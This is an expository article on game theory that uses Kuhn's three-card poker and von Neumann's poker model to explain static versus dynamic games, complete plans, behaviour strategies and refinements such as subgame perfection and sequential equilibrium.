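# Why one-shot game models fall short when information is revealed during play, as in poker

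## What is a static game, and what does a hand of poker contain that it leaves out?

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends partly on what the others do. A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers for what each player gains or loses under every combination of actions. In the simplest kind, the static or one-shot game, all players choose once and at the same time, so nobody learns anything during play that could affect their choice.

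Many interactions, such as poker, bargaining and open auctions, don't fit that description because people act in turn and can learn from each other's actions. Poker became an early test case. Ferguson and Ferguson's *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models* traces the mathematical study of poker to a 1938 book by Émile Borel and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which covers versions with simultaneous bets and versions with alternating bets.

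### A game with no time in it

In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up, without seeing the other's. Player 1 wins a penny from player 2 if the coins match and loses a penny to player 2 if they differ. The table gives player 1's payoff.

| | Player 2: heads | Player 2: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: heads** | +1 | −1 |
| **Player 1: tails** | −1 | +1 |

Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's, so the game is zero-sum. No pair of definite choices is stable, because one player would always do better by turning their coin over. Suppose player 1 shows heads with probability p. Player 1 then averages p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. One of these is negative unless p is exactly 1/2, in which case both are zero. By the same arithmetic, player 2 can hold player 1's average to zero by showing heads half the time. The value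 of the game, which is the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and player 2 can hold them to, is therefore zero.

A random choice of this sort is a mixed strategy. More exactly, a mixed strategy is a probability distribution over complete plans, from which the player draws one plan before play. A complete plan, or pure strategy, specifies what the player will do in every situation where they might have to act. In matching pennies a player acts in only one situation, so the complete plans are just "heads" and "tails". In poker a complete plan has to specify an action for each of many situations.

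The pair of fifty-fifty strategies is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, notes a weakness in that idea. When the opponent plays fifty-fifty, heads and tails do equally well, so a player has no positive reason to mix in the prescribed proportion. In a zero-sum game, the guarantee provides a separate reason to do so, since an opponent who notices any other proportion can exploit it.

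Osborne also observes that this type of model leaves out time. One player could choose on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and the game would still be static as long as the second player learns nothing about the first player's choice before choosing.

### Adding a secret at the start

Static models can represent the private information that card players hold. In a Bayesian game, each player starts with private information, called their type, drawn from a commonly known distribution. Osborne's version, which also lets players start from different prior beliefs, has a set of possible states of the world. Each player receives a signal that depends on the state and uses Bayes' rule to work out how likely the states consistent with it are. Each player then acts once, and the game ends. This suits a sealed-bid auction, where each bidder knows only their own valuation and submits one bid. It fits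 an ascending auction badly because bidders watch each other drop out.

The following card game is a Bayesian game. Two players each put 1 unit into the pot (the ante), and a dealer shuffles a jack, a queen and a king and gives each player one card. The players look at their own cards and then simultaneously choose whether to bet 1 more unit or pass. If both pass, the higher card wins 1 from the other player. If both bet, the higher card wins 2. If only one bets, that player wins 1 whatever the cards are. There are six possible deals, each with probability 1/6, and a player who sees a queen can rule out four of them. The opponent then has a jack or a king, with probability 1/2 each.

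To find equilibria in such a game, Osborne treats each combination of player and type, such as player 1 with a jack, as a separate player, so this game has six. In equilibrium, both players always bet a king, and bet a queen or a jack one time in three. A player with a jack loses 1 by passing. Betting loses 2 against an opponent with a king, who always bets. Against an opponent with a queen, betting loses 2 one time in three and wins 1 otherwise, which averages to zero. The opponent is equally likely to have a king or a queen, so betting also loses 1 on average, and the player with the jack has no reason not to mix.

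Betting a jack is a bluff, so bluffing can occur in a static game, provided the game includes private information. But a player in this game can't react to a bluff, or decide to bluff because the opponent has just shown weakness.

### Kuhn's three-card poker

*A Simplified Two-Person Poker* (Kuhn, 1950) keeps the three cards and the antes but makes the players move in turn. Ordinary poker has 2,598,960 possible hands, and Kuhn wanted a game small enough to analyze completely. The paper numbers the cards 1, 2 and 3 and allows only two moves, "pass" and "bet". Most later accounts use jack, queen and king, and they call a pass a check when there is no bet to answer and a fold when there is. They call a bet that matches an earlier bet a call.

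The rules are these. Each player antes 1 unit and receives one card; the third card stays out of play, unseen. Player 1 checks or bets 1 unit. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 may check, which ends the betting, or bet, and then player 1 folds or calls. Nobody can raise. When nobody has folded, the players compare cards (the showdown). That makes five possible betting sequences:

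| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 again | Payoff to player 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| check | check | | 1 won or lost, by card |
| check | bet | fold | −1 |
| check | bet | call | 2 won or lost, by card |
| bet | fold | | +1 |
| bet | call | | 2 won or lost, by card |

With six deals and five betting sequences, a hand can go thirty ways. The game is tiny and zero-sum, but Kuhn found that good play involves bluffing and what the paper calls underbidding, or passing with the highest card.

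### One hand, step by step

Suppose the dealer gives player 1 the queen and player 2 the jack. Player 1 knows that player 2 has the jack or the king, and gives each probability 1/2. Player 2 knows that player 1 has the queen or the king, and also gives each probability 1/2. So far this is the same Bayesian game as before.

Player 1 checks. Player 2 has the lowest card and will lose any showdown, so the only thing worth knowing is whether player 1 might fold to a bet. How much the check helps with that depends on how player 1 plays kings. If player 1 checks every card, player 2 learns nothing and the odds stay even. If player 1 always bets a king and never bets a queen, the check shows that player 1 has a queen. Suppose instead that player 1 checks every queen and half of all kings. A check is then twice as likely to come from a queen as from a king, so by Bayes' rule the probability of a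 queen is 2/3.

After player 2 bets, player 1, who still holds a queen, must choose between folding, which loses 1 for certain, and calling, which wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If player 2 always bets with a king here, the better choice depends on how often player 2 bets with a jack.

| Player 2 bets a jack | Probability of a king, given the bet | Average payoff from calling |
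|---|---|---|
| never | 1 | −2 |
| one time in three | 3/4 | −1 |
| one time in two | 2/3 | −2/3 |

Player 1 should fold in the first case and call in the last. Calling and folding have the same expected payoff when player 2 bluffs one time in three, which is how often player 2 bluffs in Kuhn's solution of the game.

If player 1 calls, the cards go face up and the queen wins 2 units. If player 1 folds, the cards stay hidden, and player 1 loses 1 unit without finding out that the bet was a bluff.

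Player 1 held the same queen throughout, and no new cards were dealt. Yet the probability that player 2 had a king may have risen from 1/2 to 3/4 between player 1's first and second decisions, purely because player 2 bet. The 3/4 is only as accurate as player 1's idea of player 2's strategy, since the same bet from a player who never bluffs would mean a king for certain.

### Drawing what each player knows

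The standard way to write all this down is a game tree, or extensive form, which describes a game move by move, including chance events and what each player knows when acting. *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) uses Kuhn poker as its main example. The tree starts with the deal, a chance move with six branches, each with probability 1/6. The five betting sequences follow each deal, so the tree has thirty endpoints. It also has 24 positions where a player must act: six where player 1 opens, twelve where player 2 replies, and six where player 1 must answer a bet.

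An information set groups the positions that a player who is about to act cannot tell apart. Before any betting, player 1 with a queen is at one of two positions, depending on player 2's card, and those two form one information set. The 24 positions in Kuhn poker pair off in this way into twelve information sets, six for each player. Osborne explains that all positions in a set must offer the same actions, because otherwise the player could work out the position from the available moves.

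Farina varies the rules to show how much the game depends on these groupings. If the dealer tells player 1 what card player 2 has, the moves and payoffs stay the same, but each of player 1's positions becomes its own information set. If player 2 may not look at their own card, player 2's six information sets merge into two, one after a check and one after a bet. If player 1 may look only after checking, the six opening positions form a single set, and player 1 opens without knowing their card.

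A player's belief is the set of probabilities they give to the positions within an information set. In the hand above, the 1/2 and the 3/4 are player 1's beliefs at two different information sets, both with a queen. A Bayesian game has beliefs too, but each player needs just one, worked out from the deal.

Farina's account also makes the standard assumption of perfect recall, which means that a player never forgets past moves or past knowledge. Formally, any two positions in the same information set must have the same record of that player's own earlier actions. This is easy to satisfy in Kuhn poker. When player 2 bets, player 1 only has to remember having checked, and with which card. It is harder to satisfy when the "player" is a team whose members can't see each other's cards.

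Finally, the tree separates public from private information. In Kuhn poker the antes and every check, bet, call and fold are public, while the cards are private until a showdown. The players get no new private information after the deal, but each public move may shift what the other player believes about the mover's card.

### Unseen cards and unknown opponents

In a footnote to *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) distinguishes imperfect information from incomplete information. Imperfect information is ignorance about moves, including chance moves such as a deal. Incomplete information is ignorance about the game itself, such as the other players' payoffs or what they are able to do. Chess has neither. Kuhn poker has only imperfect information, since both players know the rules and the stakes but neither can see the other's card. Poker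 against a stranger also has incomplete information. Everyone at the table prefers more money to less, but one player may not know how much risk another will accept to get it, which Harsanyi gives as an example of incomplete information.

Incomplete information looks much harder to handle. If I don't know your payoffs, I have to guess them, and also your guess about mine, your guess about my guess, and so on without end. Harsanyi replaced the original game with one that begins with a lottery. The lottery draws a type for each player, which covers everything private about them, including their payoffs and what they know. Harsanyi assumed that all players know the probability distribution over combinations of types, but each sees only their own type. Everyone now knows the rules and has only missed part of a chance move, as in a card game, so the incomplete information has become imperfect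 information.

The conversion requires the players' beliefs to be consistent with one common distribution, and Harsanyi separately treats the cases where they aren't. Battigalli (2023), in *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium*, remarks that the same mathematical structure represents both genuine incomplete information and unequal knowledge of a real chance move, with important differences in interpretation. In poker the lottery is a real shuffle of the cards, but when two firms don't know each other's costs, it is a modelling device.

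So a dealt card and an unknown temperament can enter a model in the same way. This explains the grouping in *An Introduction to Applicable Game Theory* (Gibbons, 1997), which divides games into static and dynamic, and then divides each group by whether there is "incomplete (or 'private') information". The simultaneous card game and Kuhn poker have the same cards and antes, and both involve private information, but the first is static and the second is dynamic.

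### Two things "one-shot" can mean

Whether a one-shot model can represent poker depends on what the players choose in that one shot.

Each player may choose a single action. In three-card poker, this gives the simultaneous game above, in which player 1 can't answer a bet and player 2 can't make use of a check. The payoffs also change. The simultaneous game treats both players alike, so its value is 0, while the value of Kuhn poker is −1/18, a small disadvantage for player 1 that Kuhn thought was plausibly due to having to take the initiative.

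Or they may each choose a complete plan. Player 1 might plan to check with a jack and fold to a bet, check with a queen and call a bet, and bet with a king. Player 2's plan would include a response to a check and to a bet for each card. The dealer could then use the two plans to play out any deal without the players. The normal form of the game is the table of payoffs for every combination of the players' complete plans. Osborne notes that an "action" in a static game may itself be a contingent plan, so the model can cover situations that unfold over time, as long as each player chooses the plan once and for all. Osborne and Rubinstein (1994), in *A course in game theory*, contrast this with the game tree, where players can consider their plans at the start and again whenever they have to make a decision.

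A model in which each player chooses a single action leaves out everything that happened in the sample hand after the first check. If each player instead chooses a complete plan, the model can represent all of it, including the bluff and the reply. Any objection to this second model has to concern the size of its payoff table or what is lost when players make all their decisions in advance.

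## Can a hand of poker be written as a one-shot game?

A one-shot model of Kuhn poker, a three-card game, gives the wrong value if each player may choose only a single action. The simultaneous game has a value of 0, while in Kuhn poker, with the same cards, antes and bets, player 1 loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand when both players play optimally.

### Where the eighteenth comes from

Kuhn poker differs from the simultaneous game in two ways. Player 2 sees the opening move before choosing, and player 1 can respond to a bet after checking. Making each change separately shows how much it matters.

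Suppose player 1 can respond to a bet after checking, but player 2 must commit to betting or passing without seeing player 1's opening move. Being able to respond then gives player 1 no advantage. If player 2 bets, checking and then calling leads to the same 2-unit showdown as betting immediately. If player 2 passes, an opening bet wins the antes outright, whereas after a check the higher card wins them. So player 1 never does worse by betting than by planning to check and call, and the value of the game stays at 0.

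Now suppose player 2 sees player 1's opening action, but player 1 can't respond to a bet after checking. Checking then loses player 1's 1-unit ante, because player 2 can bet with any card and collect the antes. In equilibrium, player 1 always bets with a king or queen and bets with a jack one time in three. Player 2 always calls with a king and calls with a queen one time in three. Player 1 loses 1/9 of a unit per hand on average.

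These are effectively the rules of *la relance*, Borel's version of poker, in which player 1 must bet or give up the pot. When the hands are random numbers between 0 and 1, Ferguson and Ferguson give the game's value as −B²/(B + 2)², where B is the size of the bet. With a bet of 1 unit, the value is also −1/9.

| Does player 2 see the opening? | Can player 1 answer a bet? | Value to player 1 |
|---|---|---|
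| no | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | −1/9 |
| yes | yes (Kuhn poker) | −1/18 |

Moving first doesn't hurt player 1 if player 2 can't see the move. If player 2 can see it, player 1 loses 1/9, but being able to answer a bet halves that loss. A model in which each player picks one action can't represent either effect.

### A game in which everyone picks a number

The other one-shot model goes back to von Neumann's 1928 paper on parlour games. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs how it works. Von Neumann wanted a definition broad enough for roulette, chess, baccarat and bridge. He described a game as a series of events, each with finitely many outcomes. Chance decides some with known probabilities, and the players decide the rest. For each event a player decides, the description states who chooses and what that player knows about earlier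 events. A final rule sets the gains and losses based on the whole series.

Von Neumann then simplified this by introducing the complete plan, which he called a strategy. A strategy specifies what a player will do in response to anything they might learn during the game, so they can choose it without knowing the other players' strategies or the results of any chance events.

Since nobody reacts to chance any more, except through the plans, von Neumann could also combine all the chance events into one big lottery and replace it with averages. For two players who choose plans x and y, player 1's payoff becomes

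g(x, y) = Σ β(ν) f(ν, x, y),

where ν runs over the possible results of the lottery, β(ν) is the probability of each result, and f is what player 1 wins when plans x and y meet that result. In Kuhn poker there are six values of ν, one for each deal, and each has probability 1/6. The game is now about as static as a game can be. Each player has a numbered list of plans and picks a number, without any information about the other's pick.

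Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem for two-player zero-sum games of this form. It states that the highest average payoff player 1 can guarantee by mixing plans equals the lowest average player 2 can hold them to, so each such game has a single value.

### Counting the plans

In Kuhn poker, Player 1 has six information sets, one for each of the three cards at the opening move and one for each card when facing a bet after checking. Each offers two actions, so Player 1 has 2⁶ = 64 complete plans. Player 2 also has six information sets, one for each card after a check and one for each card after a bet, and therefore 64 plans.

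Some of player 1's plans always lead to the same play. Leyton-Brown and Wright point out in *Imperfect Information Extensive Form Games* that a plan must specify an action even for situations that the plan itself rules out. A plan to open with a bet on a king must still say what player 1 would do after checking a king and facing a bet. Two plans that differ only in whether player 1 would then call or fold produce identical play against every opponent, and so identical rows in the payoff table. Leyton-Brown and Wright give the example of a small game with only five possible endings whose payoff table has sixteen cells, with one ending appearing four times.

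Merging the duplicates gives the reduced normal form. For each card, player 1 has three distinct plans: bet, check and call, or check and fold. With three cards, that makes 3³ = 27 plans. Player 2's plans don't merge, because player 1 decides whether player 2 faces a check or a bet, so both of player 2's instructions for each card can matter. The table shrinks from 64 × 64 = 4,096 cells to 27 × 64 = 1,728. That is still large for a game with thirty possible hands, and Farina notes that the number of plans is exponential in the size of the tree.

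### Filling in one cell

Player 1 could follow the plan from the end of the previous section, which is to check a jack and fold to a bet, check a queen and call a bet, and bet a king. Player 2 could plan to bet a jack or a king after a check but check a queen, and to call a bet with a queen or a king but fold a jack. Together, the two plans determine the outcome of every deal.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | What happens | Payoff to player 1 |
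|---|---|---|---|
| J | Q | check, check | −1 |
| J | K | check, bet, fold | −1 |
| Q | J | check, bet, call | +2 |
| Q | K | check, bet, call | −2 |
| K | J | bet, fold | +1 |
| K | Q | bet, call | +2 |

The payoffs add up to 1, and each deal has probability 1/6, so this cell of the table contains +1/6. Player 1 wins on average when the players use these two plans.

The calculation includes everything that made Kuhn poker look dynamic. In the third row, player 2 bluffs after a check, and player 1 responds to the bluff. In the fourth row, player 2 has the king, and player 1 responds the same way, because a player holding the queen can't tell the two cases apart and so the plan has to give one response for both.

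### Solving the table

Kuhn reduced the 27 × 64 table to one small enough to check by hand, by discarding plans that never do better than some alternative. Calling with a jack always loses, and folding a king to a bet gives up a sure win. Player 2 should always bet a king after a check, since the bet wins as much as a showdown would if player 1 folds and more if player 1 calls.

Removing those plans makes others pointless. If player 1 bets a queen, player 2 will fold a jack, which wins player 1 1 chip, or call with a king, which loses 2. Checking the queen and calling a bet also loses 2 to a king, but against a jack it wins at least 1, and 2 if the jack bluffs. Player 2 gains nothing by betting a queen after a check, since a jack will fold and a king will call. Player 1 is left with two options for each card, which makes eight plans. Player 2 has two decisions left, whether to bluff with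 a jack and whether to call with a queen, which makes four plans.

Each entry in the table below is player 1's total payoff over the six deals, so the average payoff per hand is one sixth of the entry. "Fold" and "call" are player 1's replies when player 2 bets after player 1 checks. Player 1 always checks first with a queen. If player 1 checks and player 2 bets, player 1 always folds a jack and calls with a king.

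| Player 1: jack / queen / king | No bluff, fold queen | No bluff, call with queen | Bluff, fold queen | Bluff, call with queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| check / fold / check | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| check / fold / bet | 0 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| check / call / check | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| check / call / bet | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bet / fold / check | 1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| bet / fold / bet | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 |
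| bet / call / check | 0 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| bet / call / bet | 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The cell worked out above is in the fourth row, last column.

Suppose player 2 picks one of the first three columns at random, with probability 1/3 each. In every row those three entries add up to −1, so player 1 has an expected total of −1/3 over the six deals, or −1/18 per hand, whichever plan they use. If player 1 uses the first row two times in three and the third row one time in three, every column also averages −1/3, so player 1 can guarantee −1/18 per hand. Since each player can enforce −1/18 per hand, that is the value of the game.

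Some of the discarded plans did as well as better ones in some situations, so Kuhn also had to check that none of them could appear in an equilibrium. For instance, a player 1 who checks a jack and then calls loses 2 rather than 1 whenever player 2 has a king, which is enough to bring player 1's average below −1/18 against player 2's optimal play.

### The equilibria

Player 1 has many optimal strategies, which all follow one pattern. Player 1 bets a jack with probability a, which can be anything from 0 to 1/3.

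| Card | Player 1 opens with a bet | Player 1 calls after checking | Player 2 bets after a check | Player 2 calls a bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | a | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Queen | 0 | a + 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| King | 3a | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Player 2 has no such freedom and must bluff with exactly one jack in three and call with exactly one queen in three.

The factor of 3 comes from player 2's decision when holding a queen and facing a bet. Player 2 knows that player 1 has a jack or a king. Since player 1 bets kings three times as often as jacks, the probability of a king is 3/4. Calling then averages 2 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = −1, the same as folding. If player 1 bluffed more often, player 2 would always call with a queen, and if player 1 bluffed less often, player 2 would always fold it.

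The probability that player 1 calls with a queen, a + 1/3, has a similar explanation. Take a = 1/9, so that player 1 bets one king in three and calls with a queen four times in nine. Player 1 checks every queen and two kings in three, so when player 2 holds a jack and player 1 checks, the probability that player 1 has a queen is 3/5. A bluff works if player 1 has a queen and folds it, which has probability 3/5 × 5/9 = 1/3. The bluff therefore averages 1 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = −1, which is what the jack loses at a showdown anyway. When a is larger, player 1 checks fewer kings, so a check is more likely to mean a queen, and player 1 has to call with queens more often to keep the bluff from becoming profitable.

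### Why somebody has to bluff

If player 2 never bluffs, only the first two columns of the table remain. Player 1 can use the second row two-thirds of the time and the sixth row one-third of the time, which gives an average of +1/3 in both columns. The game is now worth +1/18 to player 1, so giving up the bluff costs player 2 a ninth of a unit per hand. Player 2 does worse because player 1 can safely fold every queen to a bet, so player 2's kings win no more than the ante after a check.

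Player 1 can play optimally without ever bluffing by setting a = 0, which also means checking every king. If player 1 bets kings, optimal play requires betting some jacks too. A player 1 who bets every king and never bluffs can guarantee only −1/9 per hand, twice the necessary loss, even when calling with the queen at the best possible frequency.

The need to bluff also depends on the ratio of bet to ante, and Kuhn solved the game for other ratios too. When the bet is smaller than the ante, player 1 always bets a king and sometimes bluffs. When the bet is between one and two antes, player 1 always checks a king and never bluffs, while player 2 still bluffs. When the bet is twice the ante, neither player bluffs or needs to randomize, and the game's value is 0. With the ante held at 1 unit, player 2's advantage is greatest when the bet is also 1 unit, which is the version usually studied today.

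### Poker in *Theory of Games*

Von Neumann and Morgenstern applied the complete-plan approach to poker six years before Kuhn and also concluded that good players bluff. In the model that Ferguson and Ferguson analyze, each hand is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Player 1 bets or checks. If player 1 checks, the higher hand takes the antes immediately. If player 1 bets, player 2 calls or folds. A complete plan must give an action for every number between 0 and 1, so there are infinitely many plans and no finite table can list them. Von Neumann solved a version with finitely many hands, then took the limit as the number of hands grew.

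When the bet equals the ante, player 1 should bet with hands above 7/10 and with hands below 1/10, and check everything in between. Player 2 should call with hands above 4/10. Three conditions fix these numbers, one at each boundary:

- Player 1 with a hand of 1/10 gets −4/5 from checking, since it loses nine showdowns in ten. Betting wins 1 when player 2 folds (4/10) and loses 2 when player 2 calls (6/10), which also gives −4/5.
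- Player 1 with a hand of 7/10 gets 7/10 − 3/10 = 2/5 from checking. Betting wins 1 with probability 4/10, wins 2 with probability 3/10 and loses 2 with probability 3/10, which is again 2/5.
- Player 2 with a hand of 4/10 beats only the bluffs. These are 1/10 of all hands against 3/10 that player 1 bets for value, so calling averages −1, the same as folding.

One bet in four is a bluff, as in Kuhn poker, because the caller faces the same stakes in both games.

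The bluffs come from the worst hands, as professional gamblers also recommend. Ferguson and Ferguson explain that it hardly matters which weak hand a player bluffs with, since the player expects to lose if the opponent calls, but checking with the better weak hands wins more showdowns.

In this model, player 1 wins an average of 1/10 of a unit per hand when the bet is 1 unit. The average is highest, at 1/9, when the bet is 2 units, the size of the pot. Kuhn noticed the contrast with three-card poker, where going first is a disadvantage. The difference is largely because von Neumann's player 2 can't bet after a check. When Kuhn's three cards are played under von Neumann's rule, player 1 wins an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. This is the same as in Kuhn poker against a player 2 who never bluffs, because player 2 gains nothing by betting after a check only with a king.

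Player 1 doesn't have to randomize in von Neumann's model, because the random deal already keeps player 2 from knowing when player 1 is bluffing. This depends on the fixed bet size. Norman shows in *Bluffing as a mixed strategy* that the equilibrium disappears if player 1 can choose among many possible bets, and constructs one in which player 1 bluffs at random with low hands.

Player 2 has many optimal plans, since player 2 can call with any half of the hands between 1/10 and 7/10 and fold the rest. All of these plans hold player 1 to the value of the game, but Ferguson and Ferguson recommend calling with the best hands in that range, because only that plan takes full advantage of a player 1 who mistakenly bluffs with a middling hand.

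### From one big draw to many small ones

The 8 × 4 table for Kuhn poker used mixed strategies, in which a player picks one complete plan at random at the start and follows it. The table of equilibria instead gave a behaviour strategy, in which the player randomizes at each decision, using a separate probability distribution over actions at each information set. People at a card table seem to play more like the second. If the two kinds of strategy could produce different play, a solution of the normal form might not apply to the game as people play it.

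Harold Kuhn's 1953 theorem, as Farina states it, says that in a game with perfect recall, players can produce the same probability distributions over the endpoints of the tree with mixed strategies as with behaviour strategies. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger note that Kuhn also introduced the condition of perfect recall, as a requirement on memory. Foo and Schipper (2025) give the converse, that if a game lacks perfect recall, some mixed strategy has no equivalent behaviour strategy.

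One of Kuhn's optimal mixed strategies for player 1 shows how the conversion works. It draws from three plans.

| Probability | Jack | Queen | King |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5/9 | check, fold | check, fold | check, call |
| 3/9 | check, fold | check, call | bet |
| 1/9 | bet | check, call | check, call |

The probability that the player opens by betting a given card is the sum of the probabilities of the plans that include that bet. Only the last plan includes betting a jack, so the player bets a jack with probability 1/9. No plan includes betting a queen. Only the middle plan includes betting a king, so the player bets a king with probability 3/9 = 1/3.

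Player 1 replies to a bet only after checking, so the probability of each reply has to be calculated among the plans that check. Two plans check a king, with a total probability of 6/9, and both then call a bet. After checking a king, player 1 therefore calls with probability 6/9 ÷ 6/9 = 1. Using 6/9 as the calling probability would mean folding the best card one time in three. Every plan checks a queen, and the plans that then call have a total probability of 4/9. Player 1 checks a jack with probability 8/9 and always folds to a bet afterwards.

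The result is the equilibrium with a = 1/9, in which the first player bets a jack one time in nine and a king one time in three, and calls with a queen four times in nine.

To convert back to a mixed strategy, player 1 can make a separate draw in advance for each card and write down the results as a plan. The first plan in the table then has probability 8/9 × 5/9 × 2/3 = 80/243, down from 5/9, and five plans appear that the original mixture never used. This is a different mixed strategy, but no opponent could tell the two apart, however many hands they played. The original bet a jack only in plans that would have checked a king, but player 1 holds just one card per hand, so opponents can't observe this connection. Kuhn lists twelve basic optimal mixtures for player 1, which reduce to seven behaviour strategies, all fitting the pattern with the parameter a.

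The proof of the theorem follows the same steps. The probability of reaching any endpoint is the product of the probability of the deal, player 1's contribution and player 2's contribution. Under a mixed strategy, player 1's contribution is the total probability of the plans that make all of player 1's moves on the way to that endpoint. Let W₁ be the total probability of the plans that make the first of those moves, and W₂ the total for plans that make the first two. The behaviour strategy makes the first move with probability W₁ and the second with probability W₂/W₁, so its contribution over two moves is W₂, the same as the mixed strategy's. The same cancellation works for any number of moves. If no plan in the mixture reaches some information set, the behaviour strategy's probabilities there can be anything, since they don't change the probability of reaching any endpoint.

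A behaviour strategy assigns only one probability distribution to each information set, so the ratio W₂/W₁ has to be the same at every position in the set. Perfect recall guarantees this because all the positions share one record of the player's own earlier moves, and so the same plans lead to them. If a player could forget a move, different plans could lead to different positions in the set, and one distribution might not be right for all of them. Perfect recall also ensures that a player never reaches the same information set twice in one hand. The conversion in the other direction needs this because a plan contains only one instruction for each set.

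Nash equilibria carry over for the same reason. If a pair of behaviour strategies is not an equilibrium in the tree, one player can gain by deviating. That deviation has a mixed strategy with the same payoff, so the corresponding pair is not an equilibrium of the normal form either. The same argument works in reverse. Whatever its defects, the table of complete plans therefore gives exactly the right value and Nash equilibria for Kuhn poker, as it does for any finite game in which the players forget nothing.

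## What does the table hide about threats and unexpected moves?

The table of complete plans keeps every Nash equilibrium of a game, including some that depend on a player planning something they would never actually do. A complete plan has to cover situations that game theorists call off the path, meaning they don't arise when everyone follows the equilibrium. The player never has to carry out the instructions for these situations, so the instructions don't lower the player's payoff, but they can still change what other players do.

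### A threat that player 2 would never carry out

*Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium* (Hillas and Kohlberg, 1996) gives an example with two moves. Player 1 moves first and can end the game, with payoffs of 2 to player 1 and 5 to player 2. Otherwise player 2 chooses left, for payoffs of 4 and 1, or right, for payoffs of 0 and 0. The game isn't zero-sum, so each cell of the normal form lists player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

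| | Player 2: left | Player 2: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: end** | 2, 5 | 2, 5 |
| **Player 1: continue** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

"Continue" and "left" form a Nash equilibrium, but so do "end" and "right". If player 2 plans to go right, player 1 gets 2 by ending the game and 0 by continuing. If player 1 ends the game, player 2 gets 5 whatever their plan was.

The equilibrium in which player 1 ends the game depends on player 2's non-credible threat to go right. If player 1 did continue, player 2 would go left, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Player 1 can work this out in advance and should therefore continue. The threat can work without being certain, because continuing averages 2 or less if player 1 expects player 2 to go right at least half the time.

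The two cells in the top row are identical because player 2 never moves when player 1 ends the game. A Nash equilibrium requires only that nobody would gain by switching plans before play begins, so it doesn't restrict what a player plans to do at a point the other player's plan keeps the game from reaching. Hillas and Kohlberg credit Reinhard Selten with recognizing in 1965 that two players' irrational assessments can each make the other look rational. Here, ending the game makes sense for player 1 only if player 2 would go right, and planning to go right is harmless for player 2 only if player 1 ends the game.

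The problem is still visible in this small table because left weakly dominates right for player 2, meaning that left is never worse and is sometimes better. Theorists disagree about whether a test applied to the table can always detect such problems.

### Subgame perfection and its limits in poker

Selten's remedy was subgame perfection, which requires the players' strategies to form an equilibrium in every subgame as well as in the whole game. Strictly, a subgame starts at a position that forms an information set by itself, includes everything that can follow, and doesn't split any other information set. In the example, Player 2's decision starts a subgame in which only Player 2 moves, and going left is its only equilibrium.

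We can find subgame-perfect equilibria by working backward from the ends of the tree. In a longer example from Hillas and Kohlberg, player 1 can continue at the start, and player 2 then chooses left or right. If player 2 goes left, both players get 0. If player 2 goes right, player 1 chooses between payoffs of (4, 1) and (−1, −1). Player 1 would take the 4, so player 2 should go right to get 1 instead of 0, and player 1 should continue at the start. Selten proved that every finite game tree has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium.

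Several theorists object that this reasoning assumes rational play even at positions that only an irrational move could reach. Suppose player 1 can end a game with a payoff of 3 for each player, while continuing gives player 1 at most 2. If player 1 continues anyway, player 2 has little reason to expect rational play from them afterwards. Hillas and Kohlberg answer that this doesn't matter here, because a rational player 1 would end the game however player 2 would respond. They admit that this answer is less convincing when player 1 has to predict player 2's reply to see that continuing is a mistake.

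A more basic difficulty in poker is that subgames hardly exist. In Kuhn poker, every information set contains more than one position, so the only subgame is the whole game and every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect.

Peck's lecture notes *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* show how a bad plan can survive in equilibrium. Player 1 is either a friend or an enemy of player 2 and may offer player 2 a gift. Player 2 would rather accept a gift from either than refuse it. Yet there is an equilibrium in which player 2 plans to refuse every gift and player 1 never offers one. Player 2 can't tell a friend from an enemy, so the offer doesn't start a subgame, and subgame perfection doesn't rule out the refusal.

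A little hidden information is enough to cause this. Hillas and Kohlberg change the two-move game so that player 1 has two ways of continuing and player 2 doesn't see which one was taken. Going right is still worse for player 2 in both cases, but player 2's move no longer starts a subgame.

### Beliefs at every information set

Selten (1975), in *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, acknowledged that subgame perfection doesn't remove every difficulty in the parts of a game that play doesn't reach, and called the earlier use of the word "perfect" premature. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed that every decision should be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, whether or not a subgame starts there. The best choice may depend on which position in the information set the player is at, so a sequential equilibrium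 consists of a strategy for each player and a belief for each information set, including those that play doesn't reach, which together must meet two conditions.

One is sequential rationality. Suppose a player at information set u gives probability μ(z) to position z, and let v(z, j) be the player's average payoff from taking action j at z if everyone follows their strategies from then on. Every action that the player uses at u must give the largest possible value of

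Σ μ(z) v(z, j),

where the sum runs over the positions z in u.

The other condition, consistency, restricts the beliefs. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs at information sets that the equilibrium strategies reach with positive probability. At any other information set, the rule is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Peck's definition of a perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief there, but Kreps and Wilson are stricter. They consider strategies that give every action positive probability, so that every information set can occur and Bayes' rule always applies. A set of beliefs is consistent if it is the limit of the beliefs from Bayes' rule along some sequence of these strategies that approaches the equilibrium strategies.

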